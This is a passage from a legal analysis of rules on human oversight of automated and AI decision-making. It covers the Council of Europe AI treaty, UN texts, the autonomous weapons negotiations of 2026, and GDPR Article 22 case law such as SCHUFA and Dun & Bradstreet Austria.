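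Article 8 is in a chapter of principles, which each party implements in the way that suits its legal system. In July 2023, a coalition of civil society groups objected to restating rights from other conventions "as mere principles" (Digitale Gesellschaft, 2023). A state could probably satisfy Article 8 by auditing its welfare software every year, even if no official ever looked at an individual file.

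Article 15 is more promising for the claimant because it concerns the people a system affects. Under paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including human review of the decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override, and the people overseeing it should have the competence, training and authority for that role.

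Article 14 gives the claimant more definite help. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must document how it is used and give affected people enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. It must also give them an effective way to complain to a competent authority. These duties would have helped the people whom SyRI flagged without telling them. But each party judges for itself whether a system's effect on human rights is significant, and Article 14 does not require a human to decide the complaint.

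### How much weight does the commentary carry?

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the context for interpreting a treaty can include an agreement that all the parties made when they concluded it, or an instrument that some of them made and the others accepted. Amoroso notes that leading commentators count some explanatory reports as context, especially when government experts wrote them and no party objected. One of them, Ian Sinclair, used the Council of Europe's reports as a prime example. The AI treaty's explanatory report fits this description because government experts helped to write it and apparently nobody dissented.

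If the report were part of the treaty's context, paragraph 103 would help to define "effective procedural guarantees" from the start. But the report opens by saying that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it may help readers understand it. This disclaimer matters because the Council of Europe has done otherwise before. When it modernised its data protection convention, now known as Convention 108+, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed the explanatory report, which therefore counts as part of the context. The governments knew how to give a commentary this status and did not do so for the AI treaty.

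Amoroso therefore treats the report as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, which can settle a meaning only where the text itself fails to. Amoroso considers Article 15 vague enough to justify using the report this way. A government lawyer could reply that the article is general but not ambiguous, because it clearly requires that people have effective guarantees and lets each state choose them.

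If the claimant wins that point and the court consults the commentary, the court can also read the treaty's earlier drafts, because Article 32 covers preparatory work too. The drafts show that the negotiators removed a right to human review from the text. The claimant might answer that they moved it to the commentary because "effective" guarantees already implied it. With no record of their reasons, a court could not rule this out. But a negotiator who wanted a binding duty would hardly have replaced "there is a right" with "should, for instance".

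That wording is a serious problem for the claimant even if the commentary counts as context. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for duties and "should" for recommendations, and an example is only one option among several. The rest of paragraph 103 doesn't help the claimant either, because it describes Article 15 as ensuring that *existing* procedural guarantees in international and domestic law remain effective when AI is involved. Article 15 therefore protects a right to human review that a country's law already provides, but it probably does not create one where the law provides none.

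Amoroso also concludes that human oversight is the treaty's preferred safeguard but not a mandatory one, and therefore has to derive the duty from states' positive obligations under human rights law. The word "should" suggests that the treaty does not make oversight mandatory, and the drafting history strengthens that conclusion.

The disagreement affects fewer systems than one might expect. An office that refuses claims automatically but lets an official reconsider each refusal on appeal complies even on the stricter reading, because paragraph 103 accepts review after the event. An office whose appeals only repeat the same faulty bank check probably fails on either reading, because its appeals are not effective. The readings diverge over an office where a second, independently tested AI system hears the appeal, considers the woman's explanation about her sister's loan, and can reverse the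 refusal. The stricter reading still requires a person, while the better reading of the treaty requires only that the office show its appeals work. Human oversight is the only example of a guarantee in paragraph 103, so a state that offers something else should expect to defend its choice.

It is also unclear who would settle the question. The treaty provides for negotiation between states and creates no court or individual complaints procedure. Once it is in force, a Conference of the Parties can recommend interpretations, which will not be binding but which parties should consider in good faith. The Conference could declare that effective guarantees normally include human review, which would help the claimant more than the present commentary does. States could also add a protocol or amend the treaty, but an ordinary amendment would need every party's acceptance.

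### Was the weaker text worth it?

Critics whom Amoroso cites describe the lost clause as part of a trade. They say the Council of Europe wanted the first global AI treaty, so it accepted a text with less legal force to get signatures from countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

There is a reasonable case for this trade. All four countries signed, and a weak treaty that includes them creates a forum, regular reporting and a text that later instruments can strengthen. A strict European treaty would mostly have bound countries that already had strict rules. Article 22 allows every party to give more protection than the treaty requires, so no country has to lower its standards. The flexible wording can also be defended apart from membership, because if the aim is to prevent wrongful decisions, a state that can do so better by other means should perhaps be free to use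 them.

On the other side, human review was the safeguard the drafters had worked on longest, and it would have mattered most in countries whose own law does not provide it. The zero draft's demand was modest, since it asked only for review after a decision had been made, within limits set by domestic law. It is hard to describe a government that refuses even this as committed to effective guarantees. The concession on private companies made the loss worse, because a bank's customers may now have no direct claim to any of the treaty's safeguards.

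The Council of Europe dropped a right to human review to attract non-European countries, but this has so far produced few obligations. By October 2026, none of the five non-European signatories had ratified the treaty. The EU, the only party that had, already requires human oversight of high-risk systems under its AI Act and would presumably have accepted a right to human review in the treaty. The case for the weaker text will be considerably stronger if the United States or Japan ratifies.

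## What have states agreed at the United Nations about human control?

At the United Nations, states have said repeatedly that people should stay in control of AI systems, but they have not put this into a binding treaty. Their general texts on AI are soft law and let each government choose its own form of oversight. They have gone into the most detail about autonomous weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on wording about human judgment and control over such weapons, and in November they postponed deciding whether to make any of it binding law.

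### What do the general texts on AI require?

The most specific agreement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. The Recommendation allows people to cede control to an AI system "in limited contexts", as long as a person or an existing legal entity stays responsible. If the effects of a decision are irreversible or hard to reverse, "final human determination should apply". As a rule, states should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

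This may not help the woman who was refused a grant, since back payment can reverse the refusal on paper. Losing her flat in the meantime would be much harder to reverse, and the Recommendation gives no guidance on how far ahead the office has to look. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on it, but it does not require them to follow it.

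The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the March resolution, which encourages governments to promote human oversight of systems that make or support decisions. Its examples are review of automated decisions, human alternatives "where appropriate and relevant", or effective redress for people harmed by a decision. The examples are joined by "or", so a country that automates every refusal but runs a good appeals system has arguably done what the resolution recommends. China proposed the July resolution, which is about helping developing countries build and use AI and adds little on human control.

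In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an annex to another Assembly resolution, states committed to promoting "robust human oversight" of AI systems. "Commit" is stronger than "encourage", but the commitment is political, and a government could probably meet it with an annual audit.

The International Court of Justice has held that General Assembly resolutions can sometimes be evidence of a customary rule, depending on their content and on how states adopted them. The resolutions on human oversight would be poor evidence, because encouraging oversight where appropriate does not show that a government believes the law requires it.

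The Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. Its preamble calls for "meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies", among other safeguards. The word "meaningful" should rule out oversight in which a person approves an AI system's decisions without examining them. *Towards a global AI human rights law*, a commentary by the international lawyer Yuval Shany for the Institute for Ethics in AI, describes this as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI's effects on human rights.

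The Council's resolutions do not bind states, however. In the operative paragraphs, the Council calls on states to consider AI's effects on human rights when they write their own rules, and to take appropriate measures against harmful effects. These measures should take account of national contexts and capacities, which a government with an overstretched welfare office could use as an excuse for doing little. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

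States may find it hard to agree on more, because many of them want the UN to focus on access to AI instead. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had set up by consensus, brought more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements states made there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. Access to the technology was the recurring theme. That is a reasonable priority for a country with few AI systems to oversee, but it makes a universal right to human review unlikely any time soon.

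UN officials have asked for more than dialogue. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to set up independent verification of its safety (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). In November António Guterres, the outgoing Secretary-General, called for a multilateral framework by 2027. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027.

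### Contracts that no human has read

By contrast, states on the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, a template that countries may enact with or without changes. Under it, a court may not treat a contract as invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps by which automated systems formed it.

If a hospital's purchasing system agrees with a supplier's sales system to buy 500 boxes of gloves while everyone at both organisations is asleep, the hospital cannot escape the contract by showing that nobody there read the order. A court decides whose order it was by applying any procedure the hospital and the supplier had agreed on for attributing what their systems do. If they had not agreed on one, the order belongs to whoever used the system to place it, which is the hospital. The system is only a tool, and the company that wrote the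 software doesn't become a party to the contract by having written it.

Suppose the system orders 500,000 boxes. The order still counts as the hospital's, but the Model Law offers states a rule on unexpected actions. Under that rule, the supplier may not rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hospital did not expect it. A supplier who receives an order a thousand times the usual size probably should have known. An order for 700 boxes would most likely bind the hospital, even if it wanted only 500.

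The Model Law conflicts with the texts on human oversight less than it seems to. A supplier needs to know whether it has a deal, and contract law can settle that by holding the hospital to what its system did, much as the law of state responsibility holds a ministry responsible for its software's refusals. Whether the hospital was wise to leave purchasing to software is a separate question. The Model Law also deals with contracts that people have actually formed. A borrower whom a bank automatically turns down has no contract with it, so she has to look to other law, such as discrimination or data protection law. If the bank's system instead grants her a loan on bad terms, she has a contract, and the lack of a human reviewer won't by itself release her from it.

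### What is meaningful human control?

States and campaigners have pressed hardest for human control over decisions to kill. An autonomous weapons system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by Jurist, a legal news service. Guterres has called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", and wants international law to prohibit them. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross repeated their appeal for binding rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

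Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) propose a standard of meaningful human control, under which a person exercises real judgment over what a weapon attacks, when and where. No treaty defines the phrase, and it need not mean that a soldier approves every shot. For example, some warships have a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The crew switches it on when an attack is likely and can switch it off, and it fires only at fast objects heading for the ship. Nobody could react in time to approve each shot, but people have decided what the gun attacks, when and where.

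By contrast, a drone might circle over a city for six hours and attack anyone who matches its stored profile of a fighter. An officer launches this weapon too, but doesn't know whom it will hit or who will be standing next to that person. In both cases there is at most a human on the loop. The cases differ in how much people decided before the weapon started to act, so much of the debate is about limits on targets, area and duration rather than whether somebody must press a button.

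Supporters of the standard argue that the law of war, or international humanitarian law, already depends on human judgment. They rely on three of its rules.

**Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature. Others become military objectives through their use, such as a school, but only while soldiers have a command post there. Software may be good at recognising tanks. Recognising a fighter who is trying to surrender, or a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his sheep, is harder because their status depends on what they are doing and why. The proposals in ICRC (2026), a working paper for the weapons talks, are broadly in line with this difference. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to military objectives by nature.

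Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander plans to do next, and no sensor can measure how many lives that is worth, though a program might well estimate the number of people in a building better than a tired officer can. This seems the best legal argument for a human decision-maker, because the rule requires a judgment of value and somebody should be answerable for it.

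The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that these duties presuppose an attacker who can foresee how a weapon will behave. Engineers can test AI systems only partially, through simulations and trials, and data from one war may not show how a system will behave in the next. On this argument, an army that cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot limit them, so using the weapon is unlawful even if it harms no civilian.

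The argument about precautions proves less than the other two. It rules out unpredictable weapons, but a thoroughly tested system operating in open desert might be more predictable than a frightened young soldier.

### Humans who approve a machine's targets

Human Rights Watch directs most of this criticism at systems that support targeting decisions. During the American-led air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Project ASGARD, a British prototype that soldiers tested in Estonia in 2025, is meant to cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes.

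A human is in the loop in such systems but may have little time to judge. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. An army could therefore argue that it had no time to check. Human Rights Watch replies that a party that chose a faster method of attack created the time pressure itself and cannot use it as an excuse. This seems right when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. It is less clear when the enemy is about to fire and a slower method would have meant no defence.

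Automation bias makes the problem worse, because a high score can make a target look more certain than the data may justify. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover these systems, because a person formally makes the decision. An army could then comply by keeping an officer whose only task is to approve the list of targets, just as a welfare office might keep an official only to approve refusals of benefits.

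### Is the existing law enough?

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that there is no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also sees large advantages in such weapons and believes they could reduce harm. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference, according to Jurist.

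Both countries have an interest in saying this, but they also have a real argument. The law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whoever or whatever selects the target, so an army that uses a weapon unable to tell a tank from a bus is breaking the law today. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, none of which affect a machine. A soldier who sees someone holding a long object may feel forced to shoot first, whereas an army can risk losing a drone by having it hold fire until it identifies the object. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same battle, a rule requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

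A missile can hit exactly the house it was aimed at and still kill the wrong family if the targeting system chose the wrong house. Evidence that a system strikes precisely therefore doesn't show that it chooses targets accurately. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting these systems before anyone can test them independently to a common standard. If so, outsiders cannot check the claim that the systems will reduce civilian deaths, just as they could not check SyRI's risk models.

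Supporters of a treaty also say that present law leaves gaps in accountability because it places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as bdnews24 (2026) reports. If a drone mistakes a funeral procession for a military convoy, the state that sent it is responsible under the general rules on state responsibility. But a war crimes conviction normally requires proof that a person acted with intent or knowledge, and the commander may have expected the drone to work. A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring commanders to set limits before an attack, such as on the drone's search area, so that failing to do so would itself be a breach.

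Existing law therefore deals reasonably well with the worst weapons, which nobody could use lawfully. It is much vaguer about weapons that are usually right, which armies are most likely to buy. Austria told the September meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. If each state decides for itself how much human control is enough, a state that wants to use less can lower the standard.

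### The text of September 2026

States conduct these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met formally for thirty days over three years and worked on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

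The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Negotiators rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and chose one based on what the system can do, so an army cannot avoid the label by stating that it built the system for something else. A United Nations transcript shows that the chair also put on record how the group understood the phrase "specific group of targets". If an officer sends a weapon against a particular formation of tanks, people have determined the targets. But a weapon told to look for tanks in general chooses which ones to attack, and the description covers it.

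For such weapons, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, in the version that states discussed in January 2026, the chair moved this phrase from the part on existing legal obligations to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move bears on the central legal dispute, which is whether existing law already obliges states to maintain human control or whether they will be obliged to do so only once they have accepted it in a binding instrument.

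Türkiye objected to reading the final report as settling this question. Before the adoption, its delegate stated that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the text as reflecting duties that each state already has. It also wanted autonomous functions such as self-protection and navigation to remain possible within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. This last point is compatible with meaningful human control, as the ship's gun example suggests, but Türkiye's other points would leave the agreed words with almost no legal effect of their own.

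States agreed more about responsibility. The March 2026 draft stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this statement in *Box V* (2026). Few governments had reason to object, because the general law of state responsibility leads to the same result for states.

Austria complained that the consensus text had lost important paragraphs after a few delegations demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. It still called the remaining common ground "no minor feat" after ten years of talks, and wanted the parties to use the text as the basis for negotiating a protocol. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

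### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva in November for a review conference, which covers the whole convention. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had wanted such an instrument by the end of 2026. The chair of the expert group had already said in March that states would realistically miss this deadline, according to ThePrint.

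The Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates support, because the group's count, according to Jurist, includes states that were only open to negotiating one. Even so, a large majority wanted to go further than the conference did. The United States and Russia were among the states that refused, and under the consensus rule their refusal was enough to block it.

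Early on 21 November, the parties settled for a two-year mandate. The expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots thought the outcome was the lowest common denominator.

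Switzerland's argument has merit, since the group previously had to formulate elements and now has to produce an instrument. But the disagreement that blocked a treaty in November will remain in 2028, and the opponents have made no concessions. Negotiators will also have to draft the text without knowing whether it will be legally binding. A government may accept a strict clause on human control in a voluntary framework but dispute every word of it if the text is to become a protocol.

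The majority could negotiate outside this convention, as states tired of consensus did when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A similar move appears to have enough support. In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* announced the result of a vote in a General Assembly committee. But voting for a resolution is much easier than joining a treaty, and Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the armies that matter most, though it might make such weapons harder to sell and to defend in public. The Council of Europe's experience with its AI treaty is some reason to doubt that waiting for the most reluctant states will work here.

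### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

The major powers have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political one that creates no treaty obligation, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that humans control that decision.

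The Lima statement is also narrower than the 2022 commitment, which covers the information that leads to a decision as well as the decision itself. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the Lima statement is satisfied as long as the president makes the decision. But the report may effectively determine that decision if nobody has time to question it.

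In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control and oversight of those systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, while the United States and Russia voted against. Nuclear-armed states often resist the Assembly's attempts to set rules for their arsenals, so the votes against do not show that either government wants a machine to launch missiles. They suggest that both would rather make their own declarations of human control than let other states define it. Any definition would be of little use unless it also covered warning systems.

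## When may a machine decide about a person without a human?

In the European Union, a machine may make a decision that seriously affects someone, without meaningful human involvement, only if a contract with that person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. In most of these cases, the person can ask for a human to review the decision. The rule comes from data protection law, which restricted the delegation of decisions to machines decades before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. Britain replaced most of its own version in February 2026, and the EU is considering changes to the EU rule.

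### A French rule from 1978

In 1974, *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link official files on every citizen through a single identification number. The outcry led to the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms. Under this law, a court ruling that assessed a person's behaviour could not be based even partly on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

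The word "sole" has caused a lasting difficulty, because a person who approves a decision without reviewing it still nominally adds a second basis for it.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a similar rule to all member states. During drafting in 1992, the European Commission described what is now called automation bias. It warned that a machine's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. But the rule covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it did not apply to officials who deferred to a machine's result. It also had little effect in practice. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice still allowed SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, to keep its scoring formula secret.

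Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 rule in May 2018. It applies directly in every member state, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The closest equivalent in a treaty is Article 9 of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having their views taken into consideration", unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. This is mainly a right to be heard, and the text does not expressly require a human to consider those views. People may also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them.

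Convention 108+ was not in force at the end of 2025. It needs ratification by every party to the original 1981 convention or, failing that, by at least 38 of them, and it was still a few ratifications short. The original has more than fifty parties, including several in Africa and Latin America, but contains no rule on automated decisions. If the new version takes effect, it will give people outside the EU a more definite right than the Council of Europe's AI treaty does.

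### What Article 22 prohibits

Suppose a nurse applies for a car loan on a bank's website, and the website rejects his application within seconds. Article 22 applies when four conditions are met, although the Court of Justice of the EU treats two of them as one.

There must be a **decision**. The refusal is clearly one, and the Court reads the word broadly enough to include steps before the final answer.

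The decision must result from **automated processing** of personal data. This includes profiling, which uses data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether he will repay a loan. The software doesn't have to learn or infer anything, so a fixed rule that treats every bank deposit as income would count, even though it might fall outside the AI treaty's definition of an AI system.

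The rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. As in Britain, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision. Joint guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

Finally, the decision must have **legal effects** or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a welfare benefit has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, so the nurse meets this condition. An automatically chosen advertisement usually has neither kind of effect, though the authorities think it could if, for example, it steered people already in debt towards expensive loans.

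Article 22 describes a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about whether people had to invoke this right for it to take effect. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that the article is a prohibition in principle. A bank that unlawfully automates its refusals therefore breaches the GDPR even if no applicant complains.

### Three exceptions and what comes with them

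A company may automate a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The word "necessary" is open to dispute. Banks employed loan officers long before they had websites, so the nurse could argue that the bank did not need to automate the decision to refuse him a loan. Under the authorities' guidance, efficiency alone is not enough, and a company should use a less intrusive method if one would work, but a very large number of applications may make automation necessary.

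EU or national law may also authorise solely automated decisions if that law protects the person's rights. Public authorities mostly depend on this exception. German tax offices, for instance, have been able to issue fully automated assessments since 2017 unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. France relaxed its 1978 rule in 2018 to let administrative authorities automate more decisions about individuals. The Constitutional Council accepted this but barred authorities from relying solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

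The third exception is explicit consent, which the person must give freely. If the nurse can get a loan only by agreeing to an automated decision, it is doubtful that he consents freely. A bank that relies on consent should therefore offer another route, such as an appointment with a loan officer. Under all three exceptions, decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin must meet stricter conditions.

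Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For the nurse, human intervention means that someone at the bank looks at his file. He can explain that the missed payment in it belongs to another man with the same name. He can also contest the refusal by asking the bank to reconsider the outcome, not just correct the record, though the reviewer may still refuse him after a proper review.

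These safeguards all operate after the decision. Where an exception applies, Article 22 therefore allows a machine to decide without a human, provided that a human reviews the decision on request. If a statute authorises the decision instead, the safeguards depend largely on that statute. A woman refused a welfare grant, for example, might get only the ordinary objection procedure.

### Who refused the loan?

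Suppose instead that the bank asked a credit agency to score the nurse. The agency's software put his probability of repaying at 89 percent, below the bank's minimum of 93. A bank employee saw the score and confirmed the refusal. The bank can say that a human made the decision, and the agency can say that it only supplied a number. If both are right, nobody has made a solely automated decision, and Article 22 doesn't apply to either of them.

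A lender refused a German woman a loan on the basis of negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had used it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

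On 7 December 2023, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning and that, if scoring counted only as preparation, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, while the lender usually can't explain how the agency arrived at it.

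The nurse's case therefore falls under Article 22 even though an employee confirmed the refusal, so the agency needs one of the three exceptions. It has no contract with the nurse and probably no valid consent, so it would most likely need a law that authorises the decision. Germany had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it complied with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left the question to that court.

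The judgment does not define "strongly". In the German case, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If the nurse's bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 93, it surely draws strongly on the score. It probably doesn't if it refuses 55 of them after looking at their payslips and savings. A bank that refuses 80 cannot know in advance how a court would rule, and an applicant is unlikely to have the figures.

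### What must the agency explain?

The nurse can't contest a score without knowing what lowered it. The GDPR entitles him to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but companies have often answered only in generalities. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for such an answer. The bank's software had refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit rating and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms.

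The Court of Justice clarified the duty to explain automated decisions in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not properly explained its assessment, but the customer failed to get this ruling enforced. In the dispute that followed, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result.

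The agency therefore could not meet its duty to the nurse by writing that it considers "payment history and other factors". Sending him the full formula would not be enough either, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. According to the Court, it may be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell him that two changes of address in one year lowered his score from 94 to 89. He could then reply that one of the addresses is wrong, or that his hospital transferred him.

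Many changes might have raised the score above 93, and this kind of explanation lets the agency choose which to mention. It could truthfully tell the nurse that he would have passed with €400 more income a month and leave out the addresses, the part he could dispute. The Court's requirement to explain the principles actually applied should prevent the worst omissions, but only if somebody can check the explanation against the model.

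If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the judgment requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's in each case. A national law may not generally exclude access to business secrets, as an Austrian provision did. The judges in the SyRI case had no such information.

### What still escapes

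If a loan officer reads the nurse's score, payslips and employer's letter, thinks about them for twenty minutes and refuses the loan, Article 22 does not apply, even if a slightly better score would have changed the outcome. It is reasonable that the nurse then has no right to human intervention, since a person has already considered his case. But he also loses the GDPR's specific rights to contest the decision and to learn the logic behind the score. He keeps the right to see his data and correct errors in it. Someone refused partly by a machine can therefore have fewer rights under the GDPR than someone refused entirely by one.

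The EU has narrowed this gap for borrowers. Under its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of the decision whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer took part. People refused a flat or a welfare benefit have no such general right.

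The SyRI judgment left open whether Article 22 covers systems that select people for investigation. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a benefit claimant could argue that an agency draws strongly on its model if it investigates nearly everyone the model flags. She would still have to show that being investigated affects her as seriously as a refusal would. This may be easy if the agency stops her payments during the investigation and quite hard if it only asks for a bank statement.

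Article 22 also depends on people discovering that it applies. A company must tell them about solely automated decisions, but a company that believes a human was meaningfully involved will not do so. Even if the nurse complains and wins, the bank may have to correct only his case.

### Countries that start from permission

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, with effect from February 2026. A British organisation may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, without having to meet one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but this can be its own legitimate interests, which is a much easier test for a lender to meet. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data.

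In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the nurse lived in Leeds, he could therefore ask for much the same things after a refusal as he could in Lyon, but he could no longer object that the lender had no right to automate the decision. Ministers may define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could change which decisions the law covers without a new Act of Parliament.

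The European Commission apparently doesn't consider the general ban essential. In December 2025, the Commission renewed its decision that British law protects personal data adequately, even though Britain had already passed the reform.

Brazil's 2018 data protection law gives people the right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about credit. The original text required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed this requirement, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it, arguing that it would harm start-ups and the analysis of credit risk. A Brazilian bank may therefore let another machine review an automated refusal of credit. In December 2024, the Brazilian Senate approved an AI bill that would provide for human review of some high-risk decisions.

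China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and prohibits unreasonable price differences between customers. If a decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made solely by automated means. On paper, a Chinese borrower therefore has a stronger claim to a human decision than a Brazilian borrower, though the value of that claim depends on whether people can enforce it.

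### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and privacy law that it presented as simplification. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, it would state instead that a company or authority may take such decisions if one of three conditions applies. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban.

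The change would keep the three conditions of contract, law and explicit consent, and people could still ask for human intervention afterwards. But it could affect how courts decide doubtful cases. Courts normally interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if automation were permitted from the start.

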